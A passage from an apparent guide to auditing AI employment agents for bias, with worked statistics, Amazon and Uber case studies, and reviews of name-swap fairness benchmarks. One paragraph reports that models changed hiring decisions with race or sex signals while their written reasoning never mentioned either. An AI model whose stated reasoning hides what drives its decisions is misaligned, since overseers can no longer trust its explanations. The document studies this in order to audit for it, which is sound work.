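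Small differences could add up faster in an hourly workforce than in this model, because an agent that acts once a week completes 20 rounds in five months, while 20 rounds of annual promotions take 20 years. But shop staff often leave before a record can build up, and most shift changes don't determine who is eligible for the next one. The simulations are therefore most relevant to sequences such as warnings, where each step leads to another.

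### When differences cancel

Differences can cancel out if they run in opposite directions. A step with an impact ratio of 0.95 followed by one with a ratio of 1.05 gives an overall ratio of almost exactly 1, but this doesn't help the people who failed the first step.

Small differences can also shrink when a worker needs only one success. Suppose the agent grants a request for a Saturday off 50% of the time in group A and 40% in group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. After five independent requests, 97% of group A and 92% of group B have had at least one Saturday off, and the ratio is 0.95. But 7.8% of group B have had none, compared with 3.1% of group A, so workers in group B are 2.5 times as likely to have had none, up from 1.2 times after one request.

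This calculation assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If the agent turns down the same people every time, more attempts don't help them. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested for this pattern in hiring by giving ten language models the same job vacancies and pairs of candidates. The study compared each model before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If ten employers each tossed a coin, all ten would reject about 0.1% of candidates. The early versions of the models consistently rejected 5.6% of candidates, and the finished versions consistently rejected 17.3%.

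Much of this agreement probably came from the models' similar judgements of skills and degrees, which employers may want. But among the finished models, the rate of consistent rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because the models disfavoured older candidates. The retailer's agent uses one model for shifts, pay and discipline, so its judgements could agree even more closely than those of ten models from different companies, though Bone and colleagues didn't test that.

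### Automated warnings at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses show how quickly automated discipline can accumulate, although the company disputes how automatic it was. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that handles disputes over workers' rights to organise, about a dismissed worker. The lawyer said Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without supervisors' input (quoted in Lecher, 2019, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*).

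CBS News reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore site between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly a tenth of the workforce. Its system also recorded "time off task", when a worker stopped scanning packages. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* explains that managers asked workers about these gaps and could stop a warning if they were satisfied with the answer. According to the lawyer's letter, the system automatically dismissed a worker after several warnings.

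Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees. It blamed its outside lawyer for the mistake and said that it was correcting the record with the Board and that supervisors could override the process. The dispute is mainly about the last step. Knowing how often supervisors stopped a warning would help to settle it, but none of these reports gives that number.

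Another site, Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, issued about 13,000 disciplinary notices in the year to April 2020, an average of about 2.5 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Some workers received one for reaching only 94% of their productivity quota. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) drew on documents that Amazon disclosed in a case over a worker's dismissal. Truthout's *In a Year, Amazon Disciplined Workers 13,000 Times at Now-Unionized Warehouse* gives the period.

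In June 2021 Amazon said it would average time off task over a longer period, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Averaging protects a worker from a warning over one bad day, because random variation in the average shrinks as the period grows. But it doesn't help someone who regularly needs longer breaks because of a disability or pregnancy, since her average stays high however many days the system includes.

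These counts of notices and dismissals are evidence that automated warnings can accumulate across a whole workforce, but they can't establish adverse impact because they don't compare protected groups.

### Payroll and timekeeping errors

Payroll software settings that nobody thinks of as decisions can cause harm that adds up. *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how this happens. Timekeeping tools record clock-ins and breaks, and personnel software links these records to pay rules. The rules then trigger time edits, automatic deductions or changes in who qualifies for a bonus, but the worker sees only the resulting pay.

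A rule might deduct 30 minutes for lunch from every shift. A worker on $20 an hour who works through one lunch a week would then lose $520 a year, as much as she would from a 2% cut in hours. The same rule may affect some groups more than others. If group B works mostly on understaffed evening shifts and works through two lunches a week, its members lose $1,040 each a year.

Canada's federal government had a much larger failure with Phoenix, a payroll system it launched in 2016. Tens of thousands of public servants received too much pay, too little or none at all. Those errors were serious even if they affected all groups equally, and checking whether they did would have required a separate comparison.

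### Racial gaps in work schedules

The evidence on schedules compares groups, but it comes from surveys of workers rather than tests of software. Storer, Schneider and Harknett (2020), in *What Explains Racial/Ethnic Inequality in Job Quality in the Service Sector?*, used survey data on more than 32,000 hourly workers at 123 large American retail and food-service companies. Non-white workers were three to five percentage points more likely than white workers to report each of five problems: cancelled shifts, on-call work, too few hours, trouble getting time off, and "clopening" (closing the shop at night and opening it the next morning).

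*It's About Time* (2019), by The Shift Project, which ran the survey, combined several measures and found that non-white workers' exposure to unstable schedules was 16% higher than white workers'. The gap was 18% among women and 12% among men. The Shift Project (2022) found that, in autumn 2021, 57% of workers had had the timing of a shift changed and 11% had had a shift cancelled.

Storer and colleagues then accounted for differences in age, education, job, employer and other factors, including whether the worker's manager was of a different race. Four of the five gaps became too small to distinguish from chance. For cancelled shifts, 1.6 points of the original 4.4-point gap remained.

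The remaining gap could have a cause other than discrimination, because white and non-white workers may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. The other gaps disappeared, but discrimination could still have contributed to them. About 70% of non-white workers had a manager of a different race, compared with 22% of white workers, and workers with such a manager reported more cancelled shifts and more trouble getting time off. If managers favour staff of their own race, adjusting for the manager's race removes part of the discrimination from the result.

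An agent that ranks workers by the shifts they completed under their old managers will carry the earlier gap into the new schedule, even though handing it the rota might remove the manager's race as a source of unequal treatment.

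## Measuring group differences in the record of actions

To find accumulated harm, an auditor has to measure the combined effect of all the actions on each worker. At the invented retailer, the auditor sorts the year's 50,000 actions by worker, adds up what each person gained and lost, and compares group A with group B.

### One account per worker

The account below belongs to an invented worker who was on the payroll all year and normally worked 25 hours a week in five-hour shifts.

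| Entry | Total for the year | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the agent added | 20 | 1,300 hours on the original rota |
| Hours the agent removed | 72 | 1,300 hours on the original rota |
| Underpayments left uncorrected | $50 | $120 in underpayments |
| Attendance points | 6, including 1 wrongful | 9 late arrivals and absences in 260 shifts |
| Warnings | 1 | 6 points |

She lost 52 hours overall, or 4% of her rota. If the agent writes the rota itself, there is no original to compare with, so the auditor has to use her contracted hours or the hours she offered to work.

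The retailer's ten-point limit applies within a year, so a year is a natural period for the account. But a calendar year would put points from 30 December and 2 January in different accounts, although both count towards dismissal. The auditor should therefore also record each worker's highest total in any 12-month period. The auditor should fix the dates before looking at the results, because an auditor who tries several start dates can usually find one that makes a gap appear or disappear.

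### What to divide by

Whether six disciplinary points is a lot depends on how many chances the worker had to get them. Dividing points by the number of late arrivals shows how strictly the agent punished lateness. Dividing them by the number of shifts also captures any lateness the agent caused by assigning difficult shifts.

For pay corrections, the denominator is the number of pay errors that existed. The auditor can find these errors by running the original clock-ins and clock-outs, from before the agent edited them, through a separate program that applies the employer's written pay rules. Any difference between the result and the original pay slip is an error. The auditor then marks each error as corrected, made worse or left alone, and notes how long the worker waited. A correction that matches no error is a new mistake by the agent.

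This method can't find errors in the clock records themselves. The worker who forgot to clock out and stayed until 17:40 would still be 40 minutes short, because no clock record shows when she left. The auditor could check a sample of shifts against till log-ins or door passes, or ask the workers.

Canada's troubled Phoenix payroll system shows why counts of correction requests are a poor substitute for counts of errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2018) calculated that about 51% of employees had errors in their pay of 19 April 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. It also counted more than 494,500 outstanding pay requests. CTV News' *Federal government must collect $500M in overpayments to public servants* reports that the share of employees with an error in their basic or acting pay fell from 47% to 28% in 2021–22, while outstanding requests rose from 254,500 to more than 310,500.

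Old errors also do more harm than new ones. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), the pay backlog in September 2025 still held over 233,000 transactions, 66% of them more than a year old. The government is building an AI assistant that it expects to cut the time per transaction from an hour to less than ten minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. If such an assistant cleared the easy cases first, the average time would look good while people with complicated pay kept waiting. An auditor would need to compare how long each group's remaining errors had been open.

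### Uber drivers' own accounts

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, built accounts like these for 258 Uber drivers in Britain, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their data-protection rights to get their records from Uber, with help from the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. Uber's response to each driver contained 40 to 45 files, and no trip number linked the payments to the journeys, so the researchers matched them by time.

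Researchers studied what had changed since 2023, when Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. For each week, they added up a driver's payments and charges and divided the total by the hours worked.

Drivers' measured hourly pay depended heavily on what counted as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a trip. Average pay from 2020 to 2024 was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel and other costs. In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, inflation-adjusted hourly pay was 3% lower than the year before by Uber's definition and 14% lower by the tribunal's. The tribunal's definition showed a larger drop because drivers were spending more time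 waiting, which Uber doesn't count.

Averages for all drivers also mix changes in pay with changes in who is driving. The researchers therefore looked separately at 114 drivers with records for every month of the year before and the year after. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07; 93 of them were worse off and 21 better off.

Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But the median driver's share of a fare was 71%, not 75%, and only 46% of drivers still averaged 75% or more. Uber also took a larger share of expensive trips. An average over trips gives a £5 fare the same weight as a £50 one, so it missed much of the money that shifted to Uber. The amount Uber kept per driver-hour, before its other costs, was 38% higher than from 2020 to early 2022. An auditor of pay corrections should likewise calculate the total amount of money as well as the average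 rate.

This is good evidence that pay fell for most of these drivers, but not that dynamic pricing was the cause. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and Binns and colleagues had no comparison group that kept the old pricing. The drivers had volunteered, perhaps because they already had complaints. Uber's records also lacked usable passenger fares for the year before the change. Because 96% of the drivers were men, the researchers could learn little about whether Uber's system treated women differently.

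### Why 50,000 actions count as about 3,200

Most significance tests treat each record as independent evidence, but 50 actions on one worker are related. She has the same bus route and manager each time, and the agent may read its own earlier entries about her. If it was strict about one late arrival, it will probably be strict about the next.

The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes of actions on the same worker are. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between workers. It ranges from 0, where knowing one outcome for a worker doesn't help to predict her next one, to 1, where every action on her has the same outcome and 50 actions give no more information than one.

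The design effect shows how much this matters. For an average of m actions per worker:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 actions per worker and a correlation of 0.3 between actions on the same worker, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. The retailer's 50,000 actions therefore carry about as much information as 50,000/15.7, or roughly 3,200, independent ones. The margin of error is √15.7, or about four, times as wide as it would be if all the actions were independent.

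Suppose 20% of the actions on group A and 22% of those on group B are unfavourable. If the auditor treats all 50,000 actions as independent, the gap is 5.4 standard errors, which looks conclusive. Correcting for the dependence between actions reduces it to 1.4 standard errors, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

Collecting more actions on the same workers barely helps. With 100 actions per worker, the retailer would have 100,000 actions, but they would provide only as much information as about 3,260 independent ones. To learn much more, the auditor needs data on more workers.

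The auditor should estimate ρ within each group. If the agent treats the groups differently, pooling them adds the group gap to the differences between workers, which makes the estimate of ρ too high and can hide the gap. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem in repeated judgements by language models. Two models seemed to have much more strongly correlated answers than the others, but the difference disappeared when the correlation was calculated separately for correct and incorrect items.

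AI developers often leave out this information when they publish safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a developer that reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses failed. The paper found that almost no developers report the correlation or the effective sample size.

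An auditor can avoid most of the problem by comparing the yearly accounts, since each worker then counts once. If the audit has to compare single actions, the auditor can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws workers at random, with replacement, and keeps all the actions of each worker drawn. The spread of the results across these samples gives the margin of error.

The cluster bootstrap is less reliable with few workers. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated 20 people with about 30 texts each. The bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only 91.7% of the time, even with a small-sample correction. Drawing people at random and then drawing again from each person's texts raised this to 94.7%, so that method would be safer for a single shop with 20 staff.

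Workers in the same shop can also resemble each other because they share a manager and busy hours. If groups A and B work in the same shops, the auditor can compare them within each shop, which removes most of the effect of these shared conditions. If they work in different shops, the auditor needs a second design effect. With 50 workers per shop and a correlation of 0.05 between workers in the same shop, it would be 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45.

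Most workers lose no pay, but a few lose hundreds of dollars. Comparing workers by their rank in lost pay keeps those few from dominating the result. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) shows that the same formula works approximately for ranks if a rank-based correlation replaces ρ.

### Testing points before dismissals

Dismissal is the worst outcome in the account, but it is too rare for a useful test. The retailer would be expected to dismiss about 5 of the 600 workers in group A and 8 of the 400 in group B each year. The difference between those rates is only 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least as unusual about 15% of the time.

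The points behind those dismissals, which average 4.0 in group A and 4.6 in group B, are much more informative. If points follow the Poisson model, the variance of each worker's count equals the mean, and the standard error of the gap is:

√(4.0/600 + 4.6/400) = 0.135

The gap of 0.6 points is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, or 3.1 if differences between workers double the variance. The expected gap would reach two standard errors after about three months, when few workers would be close to ten points, so the retailer could still fix the cause before most of the dismissals.

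A gap in points doesn't prove there will be a gap in dismissals, because managers might intervene when an employee reaches nine points. The auditor should keep counting dismissals, but a non-significant result for 13 people isn't evidence that the agent is fair.

Annual totals also leave out when things happened. A repeated-event model uses each point and the time the worker spent on the job. In its simplest form:

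log(expected points) = log(shifts worked) + a + b × group

Here group is 0 for A and 1 for B, and eᵇ is the ratio of the two groups' points per shift. If both groups work the same number of shifts, the ratio is 4.6/4.0, or 1.15. With the doubled variance, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.06 to 1.25.

More detailed versions estimate how soon a worker's next point follows the last one. If group B's rate rises above the other group's only after a worker's third point, the agent may be reacting to its own earlier records. These models must also treat dismissal as an outcome, because a dismissed worker collects no more points.

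### Testing many groups and outcomes

An auditor who compares four outcomes across ten pairs of groups runs 40 tests. If the agent is fair and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each result must reach the 0.125% level, or about 3.2 standard errors. The retailer's gap in points passes at 4.5 standard errors but narrowly fails at 3.1. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. It suits an employer that wants a list of problems to investigate, while a regulator about to impose a fine would probably prefer Bonferroni.

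The auditor can avoid some of this penalty by choosing one main test in advance, such as a comparison of points by race, and treating the results of the others as leads to investigate.

### Checking every month

Checking the same outcome repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs an ordinary 5% test on the growing record every month for a year and stops at the first significant result, that chance is about 20%.

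Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor looks. It works like a series of bets by a sceptic who thinks the agent is unfair and starts with $1. The auditor takes one worker from each group, and the sceptic's money changes according to the difference in their outcomes:

New money = old money × (1 + λ × difference)

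The sceptic chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing each pair. For attendance points, the difference could be group B's points minus group A's, divided by ten. If λ is 0.5, the sceptic's money grows by 10% when the worker in group B has six points and the worker in group A has four, and shrinks by 10% when the scores are swapped.

If the agent treats the groups equally, these bets make no money on average, and the chance that the sceptic ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the sceptic's total after every pair and raise the alarm if it reaches $20.

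Each worker should enter only once. Otherwise the sceptic could learn that one person in group B is always late and win money by betting on her, even if the groups were equal on average. The retailer could close each worker's account a year after they were hired, even if they had already left. With hiring dates spread evenly, about 33 accounts in group B would close each month. At averages of 4.0 and 4.6 points and a λ of 0.5, the sceptic would need roughly 160 pairs, or about five months, to reach $20. A gap half as large would take around four times as long.

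Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with ordinary ones on data about credit, income and health insurance. An ordinary test repeated without correction sometimes stopped sooner, but only at settings where it raised false alarms more than half the time. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. It may miss a gap that opens for a few weeks and closes again, so it doesn't replace separate results for each version of the agent.

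In a large workforce, the test will eventually detect even a trivial gap. The auditor can prevent this by testing only for gaps above a chosen size, such as half a point. That takes two sceptics, one betting on a gap in each direction, and the alarm sounds if either reaches $40.

An auditor testing several shops at once needs a way to combine the bets. Under a Bonferroni correction, the amount for one of ten shops would have to reach $200 to raise the alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies what happens if the auditor instead averages or multiplies the amounts and raises the alarm at $20.

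If each of ten shops has $1.40, the product is 1.4¹⁰, or about $29, which is enough even though no single shop looks suspicious. If one shop has $300 and the other nine have 50 cents each, the product is 59 cents, but the average is about $30. Multiplying is therefore better for finding a small problem in every shop, and averaging is better for finding a large problem in one. Bharti and colleagues proved that a test balancing the two can be about as fast as Bonferroni when few shops have a problem and much faster when many do.

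Multiplying requires independent evidence, though, which ten shops with separate staff may provide. The shifts, pay and points of the same workers are not independent of each other, so averaging is safer for them.

### When a control hides the harm

Employers often respond to a gap between groups by comparing workers with similar records. If group B gets more disciplinary points because it is late more often, they argue that the auditor should control for lateness. This is reasonable only if the agent didn't cause the lateness.

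Suppose every worker has 200 shifts a year, and is late for 5% of early shifts and 1% of the others. The agent gives a point for every late arrival. It assigns 50 early shifts to each worker in group A and 65 to each worker in group B:

Group A: 50 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.01 = 4.0 points

Group B: 65 × 0.05 + 135 × 0.01 = 4.6 points

The gap disappears if the auditor controls for the number of late arrivals, because every employee gets exactly one point per late arrival. It also disappears if the auditor controls for early shifts. But the agent assigned those shifts, so its scheduling caused the whole 15% gap.

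To measure the agent's total effect, the auditor should control only for things the agent could not have changed, such as a worker's job and contracted hours when the agent was introduced. Controlling for lateness afterwards can help locate the cause. In this example, doing so removes the gap, which suggests that the cause is the rota rather than the rule for awarding points.

Some variables are hard to classify. A worker's stated availability may reflect past scheduling as well as free choice, because someone who never gets a Saturday shift may stop offering to work Saturdays. In the Uber study, drivers whose pay did not fall tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. Controlling for acceptance would make low pay look like the drivers' choice, even if they refused trips because the offers were poor.

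Failing to control for a real difference between groups can also mislead. In a raw comparison, the agent would appear responsible for short weeks that students had asked for before it arrived. An audit should therefore publish the gap with and without each disputed control and explain who could have influenced that control.

### When group data is missing

Many employers don't know every worker's race, religion or disability. The best solution is usually to ask them, explain why, and have an outside body hold the answers and return only group totals. For workers who decline, the auditor can calculate best and worst cases, as Gerchick and colleagues did for hiring audits.

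The alternative is to estimate each worker's group from their name and address, which produces errors. Suppose the estimate is right for 85% of the retailer's workers in each group, and the errors are unrelated to points. The workers labelled A then average 4.06 points and those labelled B average 4.47, so the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.41. If a sample of workers state their group, the auditor can measure the error rate and correct for it. But if the estimate relies on addresses, and addresses also affect how often people are late, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

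Workers and unions may have no access to the log, but they can collect complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a sequential test that compares a group's share of complaints with its share of the population. Group B makes up 40% of the retailer's workers, so if it files 70% of the complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

Some of that could be because group B is quicker to complain. If its ratio of complaints to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, its rate of harm is still at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. The method's weakness is that nobody can learn the 1.25 from the complaints alone. And if workers in group B are afraid to complain, the test may detect no harm, however badly the agent treats them. Dai and colleagues tried the method on vaccine side-effect reports and mortgage decisions, and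 it identified groups already known to fare worse, using relatively few reports.

### A practice audit with a planted bias

A textbook exercise by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, combines the problems of controls and missing group data in an audit of the log of an imaginary loan-servicing agent, which can propose harsh steps such as freezing an account. The data is synthetic and the exercise has a built-in bias, so the right answer is known.

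The lender in the exercise doesn't record gender for the agent to use, but the agent guesses it from customers' names. The auditor recovers the guesses from the agent's written reasoning and then follows four steps:

1. Compare the raw rates. The agent proposed harsh steps for 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's.
2. Compare accounts with similar risk. The auditor sorts the accounts into ten bands by risk score and averages the gap across them, which gives 6.0 percentage points.
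3. Count the wrong guesses. The agent was right about 85% of the time but mislabelled 902 of 6,000 accounts, and 314 of those received a harsh proposal.
4. Fit a statistical model of the proposals, using risk and guessed gender. It gives guessed gender a weight of 0.36, close to the 0.35 that the exercise had planted.

An auditor should compare workers by the group the agent assumed they belong to, as well as by their actual group. If an agent freezes a man's account because it takes him for a woman, he has suffered from sex bias, but an audit by actual gender would count his case among the men's and understate the problem. An employment agent that reacts to names could make the same mistake.

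The exercise shows that the method can find a bias of known size, not that real agents are biased. Darapaneni and colleagues also point out that the audit can't show whether the agent used its guess directly or something correlated with it, and that it depends on a log that the agent's designers chose to keep.

The second step is also safer in the exercise than it would be at the retailer. The imaginary agent did not create the customers' risk scores, so controlling for them is fair. For an employment agent, the nearest equivalent is often a worker's attendance record, which the agent helped to write. The synthetic log also has only one outcome per account, so the exercise doesn't teach students how to handle 50 linked actions on the same person.

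## Testing the agent with workers who differ only in group

A matched test gives the agent cases that are identical except for a signal of group, such as the worker's name. Because the workers' circumstances are the same, a consistent difference in outcomes must come from the signal. An auditor using live records has to work out how much of a gap between groups comes from differences in circumstances. The employer can also run a matched test before the agent makes decisions about any real worker.

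A matched test detects unequal treatment of otherwise identical cases, but not adverse impact from a neutral rule. If the agent gives each open shift to whoever replies first, for example, changing a worker's name doesn't change who gets the shift.

### From paper résumés to language models

The method comes from labour economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under typically white or typically Black names. The résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan repeated the design with 14 language models in place of recruiters.

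Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job adverts, one white-named and one Black-named, and answered yes or no to a phone interview for each. Both candidates in most pairs got the same answer, which gives no information about bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs. Only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 of them, and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. An employer therefore can't rely on a test of an older model, even to predict which group a new one will favour.

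The closest study of existing workers comes from call centres. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess 3,000 real transcripts by answering questions such as whether the call handler had greeted the customer. They then changed the handler's name or another detail that should not matter. The share of yes-or-no answers that changed (the flip rate) ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% depending on the model. Telling the model about the handler's past scores had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of answers. An employment agent that reads old attendance points before judging a new absence could be influenced in the same way.

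A flip rate counts changes in both directions, though. A model that answers at random will have a high flip rate without favouring anyone.

### What a name signals besides race and sex

For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers about the 30 names in their test. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black-coded names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings and white-coded names in none. They took Hispanic-coded names to belong to people born abroad in 95% of ratings. A model that treats Jamal Washington differently from Greg Walsh may be reacting to class as well as race.

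Names are also a weak signal of age, and most don't indicate disability at all. This is a serious gap because older candidates fared worst in Bone and colleagues' study of repeated rejection by hiring models. To test for age bias, an auditor has to change the date of birth or a similar detail in the worker's file.

Replacing names with staff numbers wouldn't remove every signal of a worker's group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. In the call-centre study, changing a name to suggest another ethnicity flipped about 6% of answers on average, and adding cues such as a few Spanish words raised this to about 10%. The retailer's agent would find similar cues in workers' text messages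 and reasons for requesting leave.

### How AgentFairBench works

AgentFairBench tests whether models discriminate when they make decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, not just when they answer questions about groups. Morla and colleagues wrote 48 short profiles with no name, age or other sign of group, then paired each with six names, a man's and a woman's from each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). For hiring, the model decides whether to interview the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 100.

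The data are 7,909 decisions collected in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. The main measures were the flip rate and the score spread (the highest of a profile's six scores minus the lowest).

Some of that spread occurs even when the name stays the same. When Morla and colleagues sent Haiku the same case again, it gave a different score about two-thirds of the time. This variation between unchanged runs is the noise floor, and a name effect has to be distinguishable from it.

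### Why six groups look unequal by chance

The highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores, because six draws give more chances of an extreme one. The researchers did not account for this in an earlier draft, where they compared the spread over six names with the difference between two unchanged runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias.

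If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average distances are:

Two runs: 1.128 × σ

Highest minus lowest of six runs: 2.534 × σ

Ratio: 2.534 ÷ 1.128 = 2.25

If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, two unchanged runs differ by 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six unchanged runs differ by 10.1 points on average. Nearly all of the apparent bias in the draft came from the mismatch between these two figures.

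The same error can be worse for rare yes-or-no actions. Suppose an agent issues a warning at random in 10% of cases, regardless of the worker's name. Two runs disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. Six runs are not unanimous 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the time, 2.6 times as often. An auditor who compared the 47% with the 18% would wrongly conclude that the agent discriminates.

To correct the error, the auditor compares the spread across six names with the spread across six unchanged runs. Morla and colleagues did this separately for each combination of model, subject and instruction style. Among the 23 combinations with a usable noise floor, the median spread across names was 0.88 times what noise alone would produce. Only two combinations were clearly above the noise, and neither showed a consistent order among the groups.

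### The small effect that remained

A bias can consistently lower one group's scores even if it is too small to widen the spread. To test for this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels among each profile's six scores 10,000 times, recalculating the group averages each time. If the real averages are further apart than almost all the shuffled ones, the names probably affect the scores.

Four of 34 combinations passed this test after a correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet and one each with Fable and Llama. The group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on the 100-point scale, and White-male-coded names had the lowest average in all four. In one of the four, the model would have interviewed 50% of candidates with White-male-coded names and 65% of candidates with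 Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77.

The order of the groups isn't certain. White men's names also came last on a second set of hiring profiles, but Black men's names came last by a wider margin in one combination, where the result narrowly missed significance. The hiring test had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations but only a 66% chance of detecting one of 0.5, so it could have missed moderate effects.

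An effect of this size rarely changes the outcome for one candidate. It could matter more to a worker whom an agent deals with every week if it recurred like the $2 underpayment in the earlier pay example, but nobody knows whether a name effect would recur that steadily.

AgentFairBench can't be used to answer this question because it didn't test linked actions. Every decision was a single call to a model, and no decision changed a record that the model read later. In one condition the model could request more information, but no tool ran and the model received nothing. In another, it simulated a debate between two reviewers within one reply. Morla and colleagues leave multi-step work to a second version of the benchmark.

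Later work on single decisions has also found little name bias. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five newer models 40,726 requests based on AgentFairBench's public profiles. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. It also made no difference whether the models submitted their answers through a software function, as an agent would. But when models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any group effect they measured. If the retailer's software lists available staff by surname, the agent might favour people near the top, and therefore some ethnic groups, because surnames differ between groups.

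*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste. When the models compared two candidates, the order in which the candidates were presented also affected the result.

### When realistic instructions bring bias back

Karvonen and Marks showed that a model that passes a simple test can still fail a realistic one. They gave models real résumés under different names, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version, the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates was close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2% to 11%. Three leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, developed gaps of 6% to 9%.

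Asking those three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Cutting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one biased set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the group signal changed, but its reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of them. Reading an agent's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its actions. Editing the model's internal representations of race and sex did work, keeping gaps below 2.5%, but employers that rent an agent rarely have the access to its internals that this requires.

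These models are now old, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women's names on Japanese résumés even when told to disregard name and gender. The null results from Vohra and Ravikiran are reassuring about short, plain prompts, but they don't show what happens with the long instructions that Karvonen and Marks found troublesome. The retailer's instructions to its agent will include a staff handbook, company values and perhaps a limit on overtime, so a test should include all of them.

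### What agents assume about people

An employment agent also has to guess what workers want, for example whether someone would welcome a Sunday shift. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in everyday choices like this. They had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, 20 per group, and choose between two reasonable actions. They collected 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently.

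Across 20 scenarios about communication, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels such as an online portal 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. An employment agent that reproduced this pattern might text some workers about a shift and send others to the staff portal.

The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference. The model also played the people concerned, whereas an employment agent makes decisions about them.

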